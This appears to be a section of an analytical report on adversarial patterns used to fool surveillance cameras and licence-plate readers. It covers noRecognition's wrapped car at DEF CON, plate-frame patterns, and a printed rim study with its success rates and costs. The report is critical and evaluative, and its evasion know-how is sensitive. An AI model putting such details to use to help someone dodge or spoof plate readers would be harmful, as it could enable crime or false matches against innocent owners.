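The most widely reported case of 2026 involves Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City. His project, noRecognition, trains a program to design patterns that detectors miss, and he presents it as a way for people to opt out of tracking. On 7 August, at DEF CON in Las Vegas, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera filmed the car correctly but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective" (quoted in TechSpot, *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, 2026), though he said the wheels had been a challenge.

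In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* gave a much less favourable account, describing a Donut Media video in which the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

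The September video may show the DEF CON test rather than a second one, since TechSpot wrote in August that Donut Media would release its video of that test in the coming weeks. If so, the first reports left out both the failed attempt and the covered windows. If there were two tests, the second shows that a wrap over the bodywork alone doesn't reliably hide the car.

The press accounts don't give the number of times the car passed the camera or mention a control test with a plain wrap over the same windows, which might also have lowered the camera's confidence. According to Assodigitale, Swearingen hasn't published the camera's alert logs. None of the accounts quotes a reply from Flock.

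Keeping a camera from triggering could protect a driver more than causing the plate to be misread. The hackers who took a Flock camera apart found that the plate reading probably happens on the company's servers, which can't read the plate if the camera never sends a picture. The test left the plate uncovered, however, so a person watching recorded footage could still read it.

### What noRecognition's own numbers measure

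Press accounts often cite the project's 31.7 million trials on eleven targets, a figure that measures how long the program searched rather than how well its patterns work. Assodigitale says that the trials were digital, with simulated printing and filming, and that the program had full access to the models' weights. In its best result on a detector taken from a real camera, the detector missed the wearer in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). On the public detector YOLOv5, the rate was 90%.

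With 240 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the 61.7% figure is roughly 55% to 68%. Even in this favourable setting, the detector found the wearer in more than a third of the tests. A camera that takes several pictures of the same person has several chances to detect them, so the pattern would probably hide someone in every picture less than 61.7% of the time.

Swearingen told Fast Company (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". The claim that the patterns beat all eleven targets therefore means that each model can be defeated by some pattern, but someone wearing a single shirt needs one pattern that works on whichever camera they pass.

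Several reports say that the eleven targets include software used in systems linked to Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. *DarkCogswell* (2026), hamradio.my's second-hand summary of the project's research page, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks, none of which detects vehicles or reads plates. If the list is right, the published success rates are not direct evidence about the Yaris.

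The thresholds differ too. The digital tests counted a miss only when a detector's confidence fell below 25%, while Swearingen says the Flock camera needs 75% to take a picture. If the confidence scores mean the same thing, the Flock camera would have been easier to fool, but the wrapped bodywork still failed to fool it.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train their models on them. This is a sensible precaution if the patterns work, but it prevents others from testing his claims. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that he says little about how or why the patterns work. His Kickstarter campaign asked for $5,000 and raised more than $40,000. The buyers will receive shirts, neck gaiters and other items with patterns that may differ from the one on the car.

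### Frames around the number plate

Max Harari proposes a smaller change in his Scarecrow project, which generates a grey pattern for a frame around the licence plate. Blaze Media (2026) reports his claim that the frame lowers a detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00 while leaving the plate readable to people. He made each pattern for an individual plate and allowed for blur, noise and changes in angle and lighting. He expects the frame to work across different models but wrote that he had not tried it on an actual Flock camera. Research on how patches transfer between models gives little reason to share that expectation without a test.

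Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a similar idea much more thoroughly in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader, with a printed rim mounted behind the plate, and assumed that the attacker already had the reader's weights. The reader first finds the plate and then reads the characters in the cropped image, and the rim interferes with both steps. They made one version to cause misreadings and another to make the software report a particular false number.

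They photographed the plate in sunlight, at dusk and at night from up to 50 feet away, and filmed it from above with a drone. The table shows how the first version changed the share of plates that the software read correctly, compared with the same plate without a rim.

| Test of the rim designed to cause misreadings | Change in correct readings |
|---|---|
| Added to photographs by software | −72.5% |
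| Printed, all conditions | −49.2% |
| Printed, full sunlight | −60.0% |
| Printed, at night with camera flash | +35% |

At night with a flash, the rim made the software better at reading the plate. The plate reflected the flash brightly, while the rim's printed paper did not. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had designed the rim to affect how the software draws a box around the plate, and they think that with the flash it helped the software find the plate. They suggest that reflective material could correct this but didn't test it. They also left infrared cameras to future work, so the daytime figures may not apply to a reader that uses infrared light.

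The second version made the software report the chosen false number in 13.8% of the printed tests. The false number differed from the real one by only two characters, which made it an easier target than an unrelated plate. Even an occasional false match could cause trouble for the owner of the other plate, though this success rate doesn't show that a driver could reliably pass for someone else.

The whole attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing, and one person labelled the 300 training pictures within hours. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all of the code and suggested the two main technical ideas. This weakens the argument that patches require rare expertise, but an attacker still needs the weights. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their rim would work on another plate, vehicle or reader. They chose not to test it on commercial systems or release their software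 because they were worried about misuse.

Part of the attack's appeal is that it may be legal. Texas law prohibits coatings and coverings on a plate, as well as attached stickers and illuminated devices that interfere with its readability. The ban on illuminated devices would cover an earlier attack that shone spots of light onto the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that a rim lying entirely outside the plate is legal. They cite one case in which a court held that a plate frame is not an "insignia" under the law, and two others in which a frame could be illegal because it covered part of the text. These cases concerned ordinary frames, so a court might rule differently on one designed to defeat a camera. Other states have different rules.

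Cluley notes that the noRecognition pattern covers only the bodywork because obscuring a number plate is illegal, and that it remains to be seen whether such a wrap might itself become an offence. Wrapping the windows raises a more immediate problem because the driver can't see out.

People who object to Flock surveillance cameras mostly use simpler methods than adversarial patches. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy road a few times a week and blocks a camera's view with a sign taped to a roof rake. Others damage the cameras. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear*, drivers also use maps to avoid them and discuss reflective or tinted plate covers online.

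### Why there are so few cases

Zero verified attacks could mean that hardly anyone uses patches, that people use them without anyone noticing, or that someone notices but doesn't report it. The record of zero cases is compatible with all three. Let $A$ be the number of attacks so far, $n$ the chance that someone notices an attack's effect, $c$ the chance that they recognize its cause, and $r$ the chance that they make it public. The expected number of recorded cases is $A\,n\,c\,r$. If attacks reach the record independently, the chance of an empty record is

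$$\Pr(0) = e^{-A\,n\,c\,r},$$

which falls below 5% when $A\,n\,c\,r$ is greater than about 3. An empty record is therefore good evidence only against values of $A$ above $3/(n\,c\,r)$. With invented figures, if $n$ and $c$ are both 50% and $r$ is 40%, there have probably been fewer than 30 attacks. If all three are 10%, there could have been nearly 3,000.

If the first explanation is right and attacks are rare, investigators should keep finding simple methods even where they examine cases closely. So far they have, as in the tax fraud, the phishing pages and the blocked cameras. The trouble that Swearingen's team had with one car and one camera also fits the explanation. Attacks should also become more common if patches get cheaper and more reliable. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's rim suggests that patches are already getting cheaper, at least for attackers who can get the model's weights. Most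 of the documented cases predate such tools, so they can't show whether attacks will become more common.

If attacks happen unnoticed, a careful comparison of raw footage with the software's logs should reveal people or vehicles in unusual patterns that the software missed. Appearing attacks, which cause false detections, should come to light first because a false detection can trigger an alert that somebody checks, while a hiding attack leaves no log entry. Failed attacks would also be hard to find, since the log would show only a person in brightly patterned clothing.

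Frequent ordinary errors make an attack easier to overlook. Anderson reports a police analysis in which 71% of a Flock system's alerts were misreads. Jalopnik reports that the cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. The two figures add up to 100%, so they may come from the same analysis, in which case Jalopnik probably confused alerts with readings. Most alerts can be wrong even when the software reads nearly all plates correctly. For example, if 100,000 cars pass a camera and the software reads 99% of plates correctly, it misreads 1,000. If one in 40 of those happens to match a listed number, and 10 of the 100,000 cars are stolen, the police get 25 false alerts and about 10 real ones, so 71% of the alerts are wrong.

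Officers who see many false alerts have little reason to suspect an attack when another arrives. A rim that causes a misreading would usually produce no alert, because most wrong numbers aren't on any list.

The third explanation is that organizations know about attacks and keep quiet. If so, cases should surface through court records, leaks or new reporting duties, and the attacks should turn out to have happened well before the first public report. Companies have reasons for silence, since a public report may invite imitators and embarrass the manufacturer. The public catalogue that software companies use for ordinary security flaws also doesn't suit AI models well, because a weakness may depend on the weights of one private model. The carmakers in Wang's study and the DiffSign study are anonymous, but that doesn't show that any of them has concealed an attack.

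A successful patch is less likely to go unreported when the person using it wants attention. Activists such as Swearingen publicize their attempts, and drivers who dislike Flock cameras would probably share a shirt or wrap that clearly worked, though someone avoiding arrest would not.

The lack of recorded cases therefore means more in some settings than in others. A sticker on a road sign stays in place, so drivers, road crews and investigators can photograph it after something goes wrong, and the press has reported even harmless mistakes by Teslas. If such attacks were common, some would probably have come to light. But a person in a patterned shirt walks away, and the camera's owner may never learn that the software missed anyone, so the lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that these attacks are rare.
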